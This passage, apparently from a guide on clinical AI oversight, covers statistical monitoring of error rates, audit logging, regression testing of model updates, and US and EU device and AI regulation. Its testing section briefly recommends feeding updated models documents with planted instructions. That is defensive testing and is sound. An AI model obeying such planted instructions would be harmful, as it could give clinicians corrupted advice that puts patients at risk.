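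A hospital that checks weekly samples needs a rule for when to act. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The next week's sample will contain no errors 36% of the time. If the hospital pools four weeks of samples and pauses the service at three or more errors in 80 prescriptions, it will catch the rise in the first four weeks 77% of the time. If the error rate stays at 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods.

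### Monitoring small groups

Checking for differences between groups takes many more patients. Suppose a model makes errors for 5% of one group and 8% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs this many patients from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

If the second group makes up 4% of patients, the service has to see about 26,000 patients to include 1,055 from that group. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a month would need more than two years, and would probably be using a different model by then. Comparing the small group with all other patients, instead of with a sample of equal size, reduces the number needed from the small group to about 660 by the same formula, which still requires about 16,500 patients in all.

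A hospital can avoid reviewing all of those records if it stores patients' demographic details separately and links them for the audit. It can then review every eligible record from the small group and a random sample from the rest. Several hospitals using the same version of a model can also pool their results. For the smallest groups, testing with paired cases before release may be the only check that produces results in time.

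### What to log and what to recheck after an update

To investigate an error, a hospital needs to know what the model received and what the clinician did with the answer. Patil and colleagues list details that researchers should report about a model, and most of them are just as useful in a hospital's log:

- the model's name and exact version, the date and the settings;
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents;
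- the answer, and whether and when it appeared on the clinician's screen;
- the clinician's decision before and after seeing it, with a reason for any override;
- the patient's later outcome, where the hospital can obtain it.

The record of what appeared on the screen would have settled the question about the infant's death. Penda also found, by watching clinicians work, that the tool responded too slowly for them to use its advice. During the later trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. Testing the model alone would not have found either fault, because neither was in the model.

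These logs contain patient data and need the same protection as the patient record. A hospital should also choose carefully which numbers it uses as targets. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. This feedback probably explains much of the tool's effect, but it also rewards clinicians for obeying alerts, and about 4% of the alerts reviewed in the trial gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. Counting justified overrides as successes would reduce the pressure to obey.

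When a model is updated, some of the earlier evidence about it no longer applies. Agweyu and colleagues' trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared a year later. Before a new version goes live, the hospital should run it on a saved set of cases and compare each answer with the old version's. Suppose each version answers 460 of 500 cases correctly, but the new one corrects 30 of the old one's errors and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but a clinician needs to read the 30 cases with new errors.

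The same set should include reworded questions, false premises, pairs that differ only in the patient's group, and documents with harmless planted instructions. If the developer has trained the new version on the hospital's patient data, the hospital should also repeat the memorisation tests. It should run the same checks after changes to the prompt, the document collection or the record system's templates, because these can alter answers even when the model stays the same. The hospital should keep the old version available until the new one has passed, and its contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change.

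### What US and EU law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis of its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient toward some tools that give only one recommendation. The reliance trials are a reason to be uneasy about this exemption, because physicians followed wrong advice even when they could review it.

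If software is a medical device, its manufacturer must normally report deaths and serious injuries linked to it within 30 days. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can also have the FDA approve a plan for future updates, including how it will test them.

US rules on discrimination and disclosure come from several places:

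- Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health care providers and insurers that receive federal money. Since May 1, 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This fits a risk score with a field for race better than a chatbot that infers race from a name, but the general ban covers both.
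- Since January 1, 2025, developers of federally certified record systems have had to describe how the predictive tools they supply were built and tested, including for fairness. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping this requirement.
- California has required clinics since January 1, 2025 to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

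The European Union regulates such software under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021. If software informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The manufacturer must then monitor it in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened.

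The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, treats most of these products as high-risk. It requires manufacturers to check training data for bias, test accuracy and robustness, and keep automatic records. Hospitals must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act also requires a design that helps these people stay aware of automation bias.

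The 2024 text of the Act set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these high-risk duties for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. A hospital should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. A separate duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI starts on August 2, 2026.

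In early 2025, Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues surveyed 335 US health professionals for *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), and two thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. Only 1.5% of the people invited responded, and the survey closed before the Section 1557 duty on decision-support tools took effect. Of the respondents who listed decision errors among their concerns, 77% wanted regular audits and 74% wanted monitoring for disparities.
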